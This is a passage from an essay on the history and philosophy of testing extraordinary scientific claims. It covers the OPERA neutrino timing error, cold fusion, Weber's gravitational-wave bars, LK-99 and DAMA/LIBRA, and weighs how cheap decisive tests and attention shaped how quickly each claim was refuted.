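The team also found that the master clock ran fast by about 0.124 parts per million. OPERA took data in cycles of 0.6 seconds, and the clock gained 74 nanoseconds over each cycle before a new pulse reset it. This made neutrinos look late, so it hid part of the fibre's effect. If the neutrinos had arrived evenly throughout the cycle, the average gain would have been 37 nanoseconds. But those from the long bursts tended to arrive early in the cycle, and those from the short pulses earlier still, so the clock had gained little. Strassler calls this bad luck. With evenly spread arrivals, the original result would have been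 perhaps half as large as the rerun's, and everyone would have known in November that something was wrong.

Tightening the fibre showed that a loose fibre could cause an error of the right size, but not that it had been loose while OPERA was collecting its data, from 2009 onwards. A photograph taken by chance in October 2011 showed the connector in the same bad position. This discredited the rerun, but the team could find no earlier picture.

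### Muons through two detectors

The missing dates came from a neighbouring experiment, LVD, a detector that has been used to search for supernovae since 1992. It stands in another hall of the laboratory, about 160 metres from OPERA. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce muons, which are particles similar to electrons but heavier. The mountain stops most muons that arrive from the side, but the rock is thinner in the direction of the town of Teramo. About once every four days, a muon from that direction passes horizontally through OPERA and then through LVD.

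The muon takes about 540 nanoseconds to travel between the two detectors. If both clocks are steady, the difference between the two recorded times should stay the same from year to year, whatever fixed delays it includes. This check does not require neutrinos from CERN or depend on the distance to CERN.

Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 such muons in about 1,200 days when both detectors were running. Each comparison was accurate only to about 50 nanoseconds, but averages over many muons were much better. After correcting for the clock's drift, they got these results:

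| Period | Muons | LVD time minus OPERA time (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

The difference rose in the middle of 2008, stayed the same for more than three years and fell back once the team had tightened the fibre. Agafonova and colleagues compared the period from August 2008 to December 2011 with the rest and found a shift of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds. LVD's three sections have separate clocks, which had stayed in step with one another, so the change must have been in OPERA. The drift of the master clock was 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second when calculated from the muons, compared with 124 when measured directly.

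The match with the fibre's 73 nanoseconds is slightly closer than it should be. The calculation counts all the muons from May to August 2008 as coming from the good period, but their average is about halfway between the other two levels, probably because someone disturbed the fibre during those months. Without them, the shift is about 92 ± 9 nanoseconds, roughly two standard errors more than the fibre explains. This hardly weakens the conclusion, because the shift was still about the right size, lasted throughout the neutrino measurements and ended when the fibre went back into place.

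The comparison took almost no work, since the two teams only had to exchange lists of times. Most of the data was also old. A jump of about 90 nanoseconds already appears between the muons recorded before May 2008 and those recorded from September 2008 to the end of 2010, so the teams could have found the fault months before OPERA announced its result.

### ICARUS and the second OPERA run

ICARUS had also recorded neutrinos from the short pulses. It missed the first days because the timing signal for each pulse was off by two thousandths of a second, but it collected seven neutrinos from 31 October onwards. In March 2012, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that these had arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 4.9 and a systematic error of 9.0.

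An early arrival of 60 nanoseconds would have been nearly six standard errors from this result, but OPERA's result had also been six standard deviations from zero. ICARUS was convincing because it shared OPERA's beam and GPS link but had its own electronics and its own connection to the surface, whose delay the team measured in December 2011. A mistake in the beam or the GPS link should have affected both experiments, so the disagreement pointed to something inside OPERA, where the fault turned out to be.

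In July 2012, Adam and colleagues published a corrected result that had the neutrinos arriving 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 7.4, which is consistent with the speed of light. CERN had provided another two weeks of short pulses in May. For that run, OPERA used a faster converter for the light signal and monitored both the fibre delay and the master clock. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reported an early arrival of 0.6 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 0.4 and a systematic error of 3.0. ICARUS, LVD and a fourth Gran Sasso experiment, Borexino, also timed neutrinos in the May run and found no sign that they were faster than light.

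### Why the check came so late

The collaboration's leader, Antonio Ereditato, and the physicist in charge of the speed measurement resigned their posts on 30 March. According to Strassler (2012), in *OPERA’s Timing Issue Confirmed?*, press reports attributed the resignations more to personal and scientific conflicts inside the collaboration than to the mistake. He thinks the way OPERA publicised the measurement was surely part of the conflict.

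Once the team looked at the timing equipment, it took about a week to find and fix the bad connection. Only people with access to the apparatus could do this, and Strassler thinks no outsider could even have suggested it. One of his readers partly disagreed. He recalled an experiment at Los Alamos in which an exciting oscillation vanished when a physicist moved two signal cables apart, and said that people who worked there at the time have asked about cables ever since.

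The team had some reason to trust the fibre. It had measured the delay with light signals and with a portable atomic clock, and the results agreed. But both measurements dated from 2006 and 2007, before the fault appeared, and disturbing the equipment can invalidate a calibration. Another reader suggested that the team had to wait for CERN's winter shutdown to avoid interfering with OPERA's main experiment. That may explain why the team did the check in December, but not why it announced the result first. A third quoted the journal *Science*, whose unnamed sources said that OPERA's leaders had at first opposed the tests that revealed the problem. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it deserves limited weight.

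None of these reasons explains the delay in using the muons, since comparing two lists would not have interfered with anything. *Time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Zichichi, 2012) says that the LVD group had known about the thin rock towards Teramo since 1997. The two teams originally looked for events in both detectors to study very large cosmic-ray showers. The means were available long before anyone used them this way, as with Blondlot's prism and the heavy-water test of polywater.

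The team was also slow to tell others. It tightened the fibre on 13 December, but *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) dates the public news of the two faults to 22 February. Strassler accepts that the team may have wanted to be sure of its explanation first. He still thinks the silence was poor judgement, because other physicists were spending time and money on plans to check a result the team already had good reason to doubt.

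Classing OPERA with fringe science would be unfair, because the team worked blind, published its list of possible errors, declined to speculate and corrected the result itself. Strassler objects to how the team presented the result. He thinks it should have described a timing anomaly at a small workshop and saved the big public talk at CERN until a second measurement had confirmed it, because the public was bound to hear only that Einstein was wrong. But a quiet announcement might have attracted less help. Antonello and colleagues say that OPERA's claim prompted the new measurements, and CERN might not have rearranged its beam so quickly for a little-known anomaly.

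Zichichi argues that an experimenter whose result others cannot confirm loses his reputation, while nothing happens to a theorist whose model fails. If he is right, the theorists who explained the faster-than-light neutrinos risked much less than the OPERA team that had measured them, and the team had a strong motive to find its own mistake before anyone else did. Even so, it did not inspect the connector until eleven weeks after the announcement.

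## When a failed experiment does not count against the claim

OPERA's neutrinos arrived early in every run, so physicists had a steady effect to investigate. Cold fusion cells produced heat only occasionally, even for researchers who believed in them. Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist and co-chairman of the Energy Department's 1989 panel, wanted its report to say plainly what followed from this. At the panel's last meeting, on 31 October, he threatened to resign unless it accepted a preamble he had drafted to soften the report. The panel accepted it with three hours left. Ramsey had just won a Nobel prize, and his co-chairman John Huizenga later wrote that losing him would have damaged the report's impact, according to Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*.

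Ramsey argued at the head of the conclusions in the Energy Research Advisory Board's report that scientists can usually confirm or disprove a discovery within a few months if the experiments are uncomplicated and give consistent results. Even the strongest supporters of cold fusion admitted that their experiments did not give consistent results. They could therefore discount any good experiment that found nothing by saying that the cell had failed for unknown reasons. Yet a single short but genuine episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary, so the panel could not say categorically that it had disproved every claim. In a photograph caption, Physics Today (1989) described Ramsey as "unpersuaded but open minded".

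### How many failures it takes

The odds rule shows how much protection an unreliable effect gives a claim. Peter Hagelstein, a supporter of cold fusion at MIT, recalls that in 1989 Fleischmann and Pons said they found heat in 10% to 20% of their cathodes. If the true figure is 15%, a good cathode has an 85% chance of showing nothing even though cold fusion is real. One null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85, and *n* independent ones have a ratio of 0.85ⁿ:

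| Cells that give no heat | Likelihood ratio | Where a believer who began at 90% ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 26% |
| 50 | 0.0003 | 0.3% |

Hagelstein complains that MIT's heat experiment tested only one cathode, and on these figures he is right that it proved little about heat. But other laboratories tested many more. Six of the thirteen groups that reported no heat told the panel how many cells they had used, about 50 in total. A single group in Idaho ran more than 20 of them.

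When an effect is sporadic, positive results are weaker evidence too. Suppose again that one cell in ten gives a false reading of heat, whatever it contains. If cold fusion is real, 15% of the cells produce heat and a tenth of the others give a false reading, so 23.5% appear hot. If it is not real, 10% appear hot. A single hot reading is therefore only 2.35 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and a supporter needs a long run of hot readings, or a much lower rate of false ones, to persuade a sceptic.

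All this assumes that the laboratory knew how to make a good cathode. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that its method lacks some essential step, so that none of its cells could ever have worked. The ratio for *n* null cells becomes:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85ⁿ

The ratio is 0.52 after 20 cells and still 0.5 after 1,000. The believer's confidence drops from 90% to 82% and stays there however many more cells the laboratory runs, unless the method changes. If ten laboratories each ran 20 cells and guessed the recipe independently, their combined ratio would be about 0.0014. If all ten copied the same incomplete description, their results would count for little more than one laboratory's.

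The panel's evidence suggests that the chance of a missing step was well below one half. The groups that reported heat had used different batches of heavy water and palladium rods, wire, sheets and melted disks from several suppliers. Some saw heat at current densities as low as 8 milliamperes per square centimetre, and some within a few hours. If so many recipes worked, the effect cannot have been very sensitive to the recipe, and laboratories using similar materials and currents should have seen it too. Supporters therefore weaken their case if they cite the variety of the successes and also blame the failures on a delicate recipe.

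Goodstein compares cold fusion with high-temperature superconductivity, which two physicists in Switzerland announced in 1986. Their discovery also contradicted what experts believed, but any competent scientist could follow the recipe and immediately get a sample that worked. Goodstein thinks Fleischmann and Pons would probably have won a Nobel prize if they could have published such a recipe.

### Weber and the experimenters' regress

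The British sociologist Harry Collins described this kind of deadlock in *The Seven Sexes* (1975). He argued that a scientist whose result others cannot repeat will say that the others did the experiment badly, and can go on saying so almost indefinitely. Experimenting is a skill, and the only direct measure of that skill is whether the experimenter gets the right result, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

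His main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who built the first working detector of gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. Weber used large aluminium bars that should ring very faintly when a wave passes. Since many things can shake a bar, he looked for moments when two bars far apart rang at the same time. From 1969 he reported more coincidences than chance would produce. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* puts his rate of detections at about 1,000 times what physicists had calculated from Einstein's theory.

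Six other groups looked for gravitational waves and found none. Weber could answer that their detectors differed from his, and nobody could settle the matter by testing the detectors on a known source of waves, because there wasn't one. Collins concluded that evidence and method alone could not decide between the two sides. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins 1981) describes how the dispute ended around 1975. Each of the first null results could have meant either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Then Richard Garwin, a physicist who later sat on the cold fusion panel, stated in print without qualification that Weber was wrong, and others began to do the same.

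Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of experiments, replied that Weber's critics had won by argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his reasons. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars to check that they could detect them. Weber's apparatus, with his preferred method of analysis, could not detect such pulses. He answered that real gravitational waves might last longer than the test pulses, which would suit his method better. The critics then searched for long pulses and ran Weber's method on their own data, but still found nothing. They also exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's work.

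Weber had made mistakes as well. He admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings turned out to be four hours apart, so no wave could have caused them. This resembles Wood's test with the missing prism, although nobody had planned it.

Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that calibration need not have ended the dispute, because physicists could still argue about whether an artificial pulse affects a bar the same way a gravitational wave does. Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused to accept the test. Collins also says that Franklin misreads him, and denies thinking that the critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible.

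Collins is right that logic never forces a defender to accept a calibration, which is Duhem's point about auxiliary assumptions. But to reject the calibration, Weber would have had to explain why his bars responded to gravitational waves and not to an ordinary push of the same energy. He had suggested that a weak wave might release energy already stored in the metal. The Scottish physicist Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by sending pulses too weak to detect into their own bar for two months, and none grew large enough to register. A defender could object that those pulses were artificial too, but he would then be assuming a new property of aluminium just to save the claim.

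Weber defended his results until he died in 2000. In 1976 he answered the charge that he had adjusted his detection threshold to get the result he wanted by presenting data that showed an effect at several thresholds. According to Nautilus, nobody published a reply. A German group published one more null result in 1978, because its detectors were as similar to Weber's as it could make them. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments.

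Calibration helped less with cold fusion. A chemist can check a calorimeter with a heater and a neutron counter with a neutron source, so the regress does not apply to the measuring instruments, but it still applies to the cathode. If the only sign of a good cathode is that it produces heat, then every null result can be blamed on a bad cathode.

In December 1993 supporters thought they had found an independent sign. At a conference in Hawaii, American and Japanese groups reported that heat never appeared unless the palladium held at least 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms, and that above this threshold it almost always did. This was a great improvement, because a doubter could measure the loading without knowing whether the cell was hot. If 95% of cathodes above the threshold gave heat, a single null result from one of them would have a ratio of about 0.05, almost as strong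 as twenty null results under the old odds. But few experimenters could get that much deuterium into the metal.

### Langmuir's symptoms

Some scientists thought they could recognise a false claim by how its supporters behaved, without waiting for a decisive test. Langmuir, who named pathological science in a talk to General Electric scientists in December 1953, listed six symptoms. The effect is about equally strong however strong its cause is, and it stays close to the limit of detection. Supporters claim great accuracy, propose fantastic theories and meet criticism with excuses made up on the spot. Their numbers rise to about half of those involved and then fall away. N-rays, one of his examples, fit this list well.

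Denis Rousseau, who had found that polywater resembled his own sweat, included polywater and cold fusion among his cases in a 1992 *American Scientist* article. He kept two features, a weak effect and a readiness to ignore established theory, and added a third, that the investigators cannot bring themselves to do the experiment that would settle the question. Blondlot refused a test with sealed boxes, and Fleischmann and Pons published no comparison of their heat measurements with ordinary water.

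One objection is that people choose the examples after they know who was wrong. Raymond Davis spent decades extracting a few atoms a week from a huge tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota mine, and found only about a third of the solar neutrinos that theory predicted. His effect was tiny and contradicted the accepted account, but he was right. The chemist Henry Bauer argued in 2002 that nobody can clearly distinguish the research practices in the N-ray, polywater and cold fusion affairs from those of revolutionary science, and that scientists should drop the term "pathological science".

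Messinger and colleagues find the same fault in an article by David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, who asked in March 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished off cold fusion sooner. They point out that this advice is safe to follow only after the question is settled. Lindley's models of confident dismissal were Lord Kelvin, who was wrong about the age of the sun, and Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as moonshine.

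Rousseau's third feature is least vulnerable to this objection, because an observer can check it while the dispute is still going on by asking what test the supporters would accept and whether they have run it. The answers differ among supporters. OPERA's team was slow to examine its fibre, but it did so. Scaramuzzi's group in Frascati did not avoid the test either, whatever was wrong with its results. After the Baltimore meeting, the group bought one of the best neutron detectors available and installed it under Gran Sasso, where rock blocks most of the cosmic rays. It later ran heat experiments with both heavy and ordinary water.

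### Cold fusion after 1990

The American government stopped paying for cold fusion research, but a Toyota subsidiary built Fleischmann and Pons a laboratory in Nice, and Japan's trade ministry promised $30 million over four years. In December 1993, Scaramuzzi spoke to physicists at the University of Rome, who, by Goodstein's account, listened politely but took none of it in. He told them that his cells had given a few watts of heat for tens of hours at a time, though unpredictably and only with heavy water. Other groups, he said, had answered the main criticisms from 1989 by stirring their cells and by showing that the heat exceeded any energy the cell could have stored beforehand.

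Scaramuzzi also reported that some groups were now seeing heat with ordinary water, which should have contained almost nothing to fuse. This is what one would expect if the heat were an error that can affect any cell. Goodstein did not believe in cold fusion, but he found the data impressive and thought that skilled rivals should examine them and try hard to prove them wrong.

In late 2003 some researchers asked the Energy Department for another review of cold fusion. James Decker, a senior department official, said in Physics Today's *DOE Warms to Cold Fusion* that there might be some interesting science in it. In 2004 eighteen reviewers read a survey by supporters, and nine of them also attended a day of presentations. A third of the eighteen were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place. Nearly all the reviewers agreed that agencies should consider well-designed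 individual proposals. Supporters complained that money remained as hard to get as before.

Google funded the most careful outside attempt, which began in 2015 and involved about 12 projects and 30 researchers. It kept the work secret until the researchers published in *Nature* in 2019. They found no evidence of cold fusion, but wrote that nobody, including themselves, had credibly produced the conditions under which it is supposed to occur, so the 1989 verdict might have been premature. In terms of the calculation above, they had ruled out many procedures without being sure they had tried the right one.

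The European Union then gave nearly €4 million to one project and €5.7 million to another. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy research, followed in 2023 with about $10 million for eight projects. Its officials described a stalemate in which researchers could not get funding without convincing results, which they could not produce without funding. They wanted at least one "reference experiment" that any competent laboratory could repeat on demand. They also favoured detecting neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles over measuring heat, as critics had urged since 1989, because heat alone does not show that a nuclear reaction has occurred.

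Messinger and colleagues think the early reports show better-instrumented searches for radiation. But in January 2026 they still wrote that ARPA-E's programme "might" achieve the reference experiment. In the meantime, they offer at most a 2024 experiment that they think could serve as one.

A paper that *Nature* published in August 2025 does not vindicate cold fusion, though it is easy to read that way. Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the Google-funded team, and his group at the University of British Columbia fired energetic deuterium ions into a palladium target. When they used an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium into the same target, the fusion rate rose by about 15%. They counted neutrons instead of measuring heat, so the evidence that fusion took place is strong.

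The ions, however, were moving fast enough to fuse in the ordinary way, as physicists have done with such beams for decades. Extra deuterium in the metal gives the beam more nuclei to hit. The experiment shows that electrochemistry can modestly increase a known reaction, but not that deuterium fuses in palladium without a beam or that Fleischmann and Pons measured real heat. The apparatus also used vastly more energy than the fusion released.

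### Were the 1989 tests replications?

Messinger and colleagues argue that most of the cold fusion experiments between March and October 1989 were not replications. They say a replication requires a complete description of the original experiment and a close match in materials, methods and measuring equipment. Fleischmann and Pons had left out or described only vaguely how they prepared the palladium, how they filled it with deuterium, the shape of the cell and the calibration. Hagelstein thinks the best early account was their patent application, which became public about a year later and still lacked detail. Scientists improvised their own experiments and called them failed replications, which made a lack of information about the original experiment look like a refutation.

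The late Michael McKubre, a leading cold fusion researcher, knew of only one exact copy of Fleischmann and Pons's experiment, by a French team under Georges Lonchampt in 1996. The team reported excess heat of up to 5% below 70°C, about 10% from 70°C to boiling point, and as much as 150% at boiling. It estimated its maximum error at 1% of the input power, and expected the error to be largest at high temperatures, where it found the most excess heat.

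The three authors are open about their interest in the outcome and call their history "partial" in both senses. Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team that ARPA-E funds to study the subject, and both received money from the Anthropocene Institute. Price has defended the field in print since 2015. None of this makes their argument wrong, but they judge it highly probable that the critics threw away interesting new science, and readers should know that Messinger and Metzler are working to find it.

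The 1989 report had already noted that when a group that saw heat gave complete cells or materials to another laboratory, the second laboratory usually did not confirm the heat. A missing recipe cannot easily explain these failures, and it explains even less about the tests on the claimants' own equipment and data, such as the weeks of monitoring in Pons's laboratory and the analysis of the Utah gamma-ray peak. Messinger and colleagues concede that Fleischmann and Pons blundered over that peak.

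If their definition means that an improvised cell that stays cold is not a failed replication, it also excludes the successes announced in the spring of 1989, because those laboratories had the same incomplete description as the ones that failed. Messinger and colleagues have a stronger argument about the single-cathode heat tests, which deserved less weight than many people gave them.

### The reputation trap and the cost of a wrongful dismissal

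Price thinks the reasoning that keeps people away from cold fusion is circular. He says scientists ignore new results because they are sure the field is pseudoscience, and they are sure of this because experiments failed in 1989. In his view, anyone who checks the new results risks becoming an outcast too. The physicist Julian Schwinger, who had a Nobel prize to protect him, submitted a paper in August 1989 that proposed experiments to test a possible mechanism. The reviewers' contempt led him to resign from the American Physical Society. Robert Duncan, a physicist at the University of Missouri, visited an Israeli laboratory in 2009 for the television programme *60 Minutes* and said that its excess heat seemed real. An Ivy League professor rang to tell him off and refused to go through the data with him.

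These stories show that a trap existed, but not that any of the ideas caught in it were valuable. Price also argues that with cold fusion we should not wait to find out. Investigating a false claim wastes some time and money, while dismissing a true one could deprive the world of a source of clean energy. He borrows the principle from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. On this view, the 1989 panel, which found no convincing evidence for cold fusion, should instead have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it.

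A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. If a working technology were worth a trillion dollars, a $10 million programme would pay for itself by raising the chance of getting one by more than 1 in 100,000. But that chance depends on whether the programme can test the claim, as well as on whether the claim is true. When an effect is sporadic and nobody knows the recipe for producing it, another null result changes almost nobody's mind, however high the stakes. Proponents of other improbable energy schemes could cite the same trillion dollars, so Peirce's question of which to study first remains. The argument supports ARPA-E's search for a repeatable experiment much more strongly than it supports running more cells of the old kind. It is also partly consistent with the view of the panel, which favoured modest funding for careful work.

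Price's own experience suggests that mistaken enthusiasm can be expensive too. Andrea Rossi, the engineer whose reactor he backed in a 2011 bet, let Swedish and Italian physicists test a device twice, once for a month, and they reported far more heat than chemistry could explain. In 2015 Price thought that fraud or a large error looked increasingly unlikely. The following year an expert reported that a larger plant in Florida had produced many times the energy it used throughout a one-year test. Rossi's backers did not believe the report and refused to pay him an $89 million success fee. He sued them, and they settled in 2017. Price says that neither the court documents nor a demonstration he attended in Stockholm that November inspired much confidence.

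## Whether claims without a cheap test are ignored

The idea that scientists ignore startling claims they cannot test cheaply is separate from the idea that cheap decisive tests explain why they rejected claims like N-rays so quickly. The four cases bear mainly on the second idea, since all four claims were refuted.

| Claim | First report | Wide attention | Decisive test | Who ran it | Rough cost |
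|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | March 1903 | Late 1903 | September 1904 | Robert Wood | A trip to Nancy and three hours in a dark room |
| Polywater | 1962 | June 1969 | March 1970 | Rousseau and Porto | Chemical analysis with a laboratory's own instruments |
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | March 1989 | May 1989 | Caltech, MIT, Harwell and others | At Caltech, up to 20 people for six weeks |
| OPERA neutrinos | September 2011 | September 2011 | December 2011 | The OPERA team | About a week, for people with access to the detector |

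Cold fusion and OPERA best fit the claim that refutation took only months. N-rays lasted eighteen months from the first report, and polywater lasted nearly eight years. They fit the claim only if we start counting when many scientists were paying attention, which gives roughly ten months for N-rays and nine for polywater. That starting point is convenient for the claim, and counting until the last supporters gave up would give much longer times.

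Attention seems to have mattered more than how cheap the test was. In the N-ray, polywater and OPERA affairs, people could have exposed the error well before the test that settled the matter. Cheap tests explain why these disputes ended soon after many people started looking for an answer, but not why people started looking.

### Who bothers to test a claim

A scientist who is deciding whether to test someone else's claim can compare the likely rewards with the costs. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true, *G* the gain from helping to confirm it, and *R* the credit for refuting it. Let *C* be the cost in time and money, and *S* the expected damage to the scientist's reputation. The test is worth running if:

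*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *R* > *C* + *S*

This resembles Peirce's rule for choosing research, except that it counts the rewards to one scientist instead of the value of the knowledge to everyone. The figures below are invented, and measure everything in weeks of ordinary work:

| | Famous professor's claim | Stranger's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is true | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gain if it is true | 1,000 weeks | 1,000 weeks |
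| Credit for refuting it | 10 weeks | None |
| Expected reward | 19.9 weeks | 0.01 weeks |
| Cost of the test | 6 weeks | 0.2 weeks (one day) |
| Damage to reputation | None | None |

The scientist should spend six weeks testing the professor's claim but not spend a day on the stranger's. In a 40-hour week, 0.01 weeks is 24 minutes, barely enough time to read the letter.

Even a scientist who was certain that the professor was wrong would run the test, because the credit for refuting him is worth ten weeks of work and the test takes six. This may be why laboratories spend so much time on claims that most physicists disbelieve. Refuting a stranger earns less credit, because nobody believed the stranger. The credit can also be smaller than people expect, if Diamond is right that writing about polywater reduced even its critics' citations.

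The professor's claim can also become unattractive to test. Suppose several laboratories find nothing, so the chance that he is right falls to 1 in 1,000 and the credit for refuting him has gone to someone else. The expected reward is now one week, while the test still takes six weeks, even before counting any damage from the reputation trap.

Eunice Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist, filled a glass tube with carbon dioxide, put it in the sun and measured how it heated up. In 1856 she suggested that the earth would have been warmer if its air had once held more of the gas. She was right, and almost anyone could have repeated the experiment. But scientists ignored her short note because it came from an unknown woman far from the centres of research, according to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics. John Tyndall, who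 had not heard of her work, identified the main heat-trapping gases three years later.

### LK-99

Little-known researchers can still attract attention if their claim would be valuable enough if true. In late July 2023 a team led by Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim, at a start-up in Seoul, announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor (a material with no electrical resistance). They said it worked at normal pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127°C, whereas all confirmed superconductors needed severe cold or enormous pressure. The recipe was public, and dozens of groups tried it.

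*How Science Sleuths Showed LK-99 Isn't a Superconductor* (Garisto, 2023) describes how researchers settled the question in about three weeks. The Seoul team's main evidence for superconductivity was a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet and a tenfold drop in the material's resistivity, a measure of how strongly it resists current, as it cooled past 104.8°C.

Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist who worked in finance, noticed that one edge of the sample seemed to stick to the magnet. He glued iron filings to a pellet of graphite shavings and filmed it doing the same thing. On 7 August a group at Peking University reported that its own samples half floated because they were weakly ferromagnetic, meaning they had a weak form of the magnetism found in iron.

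Prashant Jain, a chemist in Illinois, recognised the temperature as the one at which copper sulphide changes its crystal structure, about 104°C. The recipe for LK-99 leaves plenty of copper and sulphur over. On 8 August a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported on two samples, one containing 5% copper sulphide and the other 70%. As they cooled, the resistivity of the first rose smoothly, while that of the second fell sharply near 112°C. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) reports that the resistivity of pure copper sulphide falls by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at about the same temperature. On 14 August a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart announced that it had grown crystals of LK-99 without any sulphur, and that they were purple, transparent and insulating.

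The early failures to find superconductivity had not been conclusive, because the recipe was imprecise and samples differed even within one laboratory. A defender could have blamed the recipe, as supporters of cold fusion did. It was harder to answer people who had reproduced the effects and shown what caused them. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), which appeared that November, reports that samples made by the Seoul recipe showed the odd electrical and magnetic behaviour, and so did pure copper sulphide, but LK-99 without copper sulphide did not. The only thing left to test was the Seoul team's own material, which the team had not shared.

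### DAMA/LIBRA

Scientists could not cheaply test the DAMA collaboration's reported signs of dark matter, but they did not ignore them. Dark matter is the unseen material that makes up about 27% of the energy in the universe. If it consists of particles spread through our galaxy, the earth should meet them faster in June, when it moves in the same direction as the sun, than in December. DAMA looked for this yearly change under Gran Sasso, using sodium iodide crystals that flash when a particle hits them. It reported a hint of the change in 1997, claimed a detection after seven years of data, and ran a larger experiment called DAMA/LIBRA until 2024. The signal is now 13.7 standard deviations from zero, so chance cannot explain it.

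Detectors filled with xenon are more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA to the most popular kind of dark matter particle, and have found no dark matter. But *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026) explains that comparing different materials requires assumptions about the particle and about how the galaxy's dark matter moves. A defender of DAMA could say, as Weber did about his gravitational waves, that the other detectors were not testing for the same thing. A second sodium iodide detector would avoid most of these assumptions, because dark matter should produce the same signal in the same material anywhere on Earth.

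Such a detector was hard to build because the crystals must contain very little radioactive material, and few groups could make them pure enough. The signal is also tiny compared with the background. ANAIS, a Spanish experiment with 112.5 kilograms of sodium iodide, recorded about 3.2 background flashes a day per kilogram for each keV (thousand electronvolts) of the energy range. The yearly change that DAMA reported is about 0.01 in the same units, or about a third of one per cent of that background.

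The ANAIS team therefore needed years of data. After six years, its error was 0.0025. Random error shrinks with the square root of the running time, so after one year the error would have been about 0.006, and even a real signal would have been less than two standard errors from zero. CAPA's *The ANAIS experiment does not observe the dark matter wind* (2025), a statement from the team's institute, says that developing the detectors and perfecting the experiment took twenty years.

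A second experiment, COSINE-100, collected data in South Korea from 2016 to 2023. Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*, put the two experiments' results together:

| Energy range | Yearly change in DAMA/LIBRA | Yearly change in ANAIS and COSINE-100 | Disagreement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 keV | 0.0105 ± 0.0011 | 0.0005 ± 0.0019 | 4.68 |
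| 2–6 keV | 0.0102 ± 0.0008 | 0.0027 ± 0.0021 | 3.53 |

Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, the result for the wider range is tens of thousands of times more likely if there is no yearly change than if dark matter causes DAMA's signal. For the narrower range, the ratio is a hundred or more. *Hunting dark matter* (2026) reports that ANAIS alone excludes the signal at four standard deviations and COSINE-100 alone at three.

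When a particle hits a nucleus in the crystal, only part of the energy turns into light. Both teams worried about assuming that this fraction was the same in DAMA's crystals as in theirs. The ANAIS team measured the fraction in its own crystals and adjusted the energy range to match. The sodium results still disagreed with DAMA's by 4.2 standard deviations.

Nobody has explained what DAMA saw. Its method subtracts the average count for each year, which can create a false yearly pattern if the background drifts. *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method* (Adhikari, Carlin and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to COSINE-100's data and produced such a pattern, but it peaked nearly six months away from DAMA's. The background would have to rise steadily to match DAMA's timing, but radioactive contamination normally decays. DAMA has not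 published its data, so outsiders cannot repeat its analysis. The ANAIS team hopes to study some of DAMA's detectors in Spain, which would check the equipment directly, as OPERA did when it inspected its fibre.

Physicists never ignored DAMA's claim, and they argued about it for 28 years before the combined result. Groups in Britain, South Korea, Spain, the United States and Australia built or planned detectors at least partly to check it. Under the model, the likely reasons are that discovering dark matter would be an enormous gain and that DAMA had said exactly what others should see. The new detectors could also look for other kinds of dark matter, so the teams would get useful results even if DAMA was wrong.

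### String theory

Unlike DAMA's claim, which had a slow but definite test, string theory has no definite test that anyone can run. The theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, and observing them directly would probably take around 10¹⁵ times the energy of CERN's largest collider. Nobody has refuted the theory, but physicists haven't ignored it. Thousands have worked on it since the 1980s, and critics such as Peter Woit and Lee Smolin have written books against it.

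Theorists had other reasons to take string theory seriously. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that mathematical inconsistencies that could have ruined the theory cancel out in some versions of it. Their calculation was a cheap test that string theory could have failed, and interest grew rapidly after it passed. Passing is only modest evidence that the theory is true, since a consistent theory can still be false. But it gave physicists a reason to continue, and they have found uses for the mathematics in other problems. Scientists can work on a claim for decades without a decisive experiment if the work is useful in other ways.

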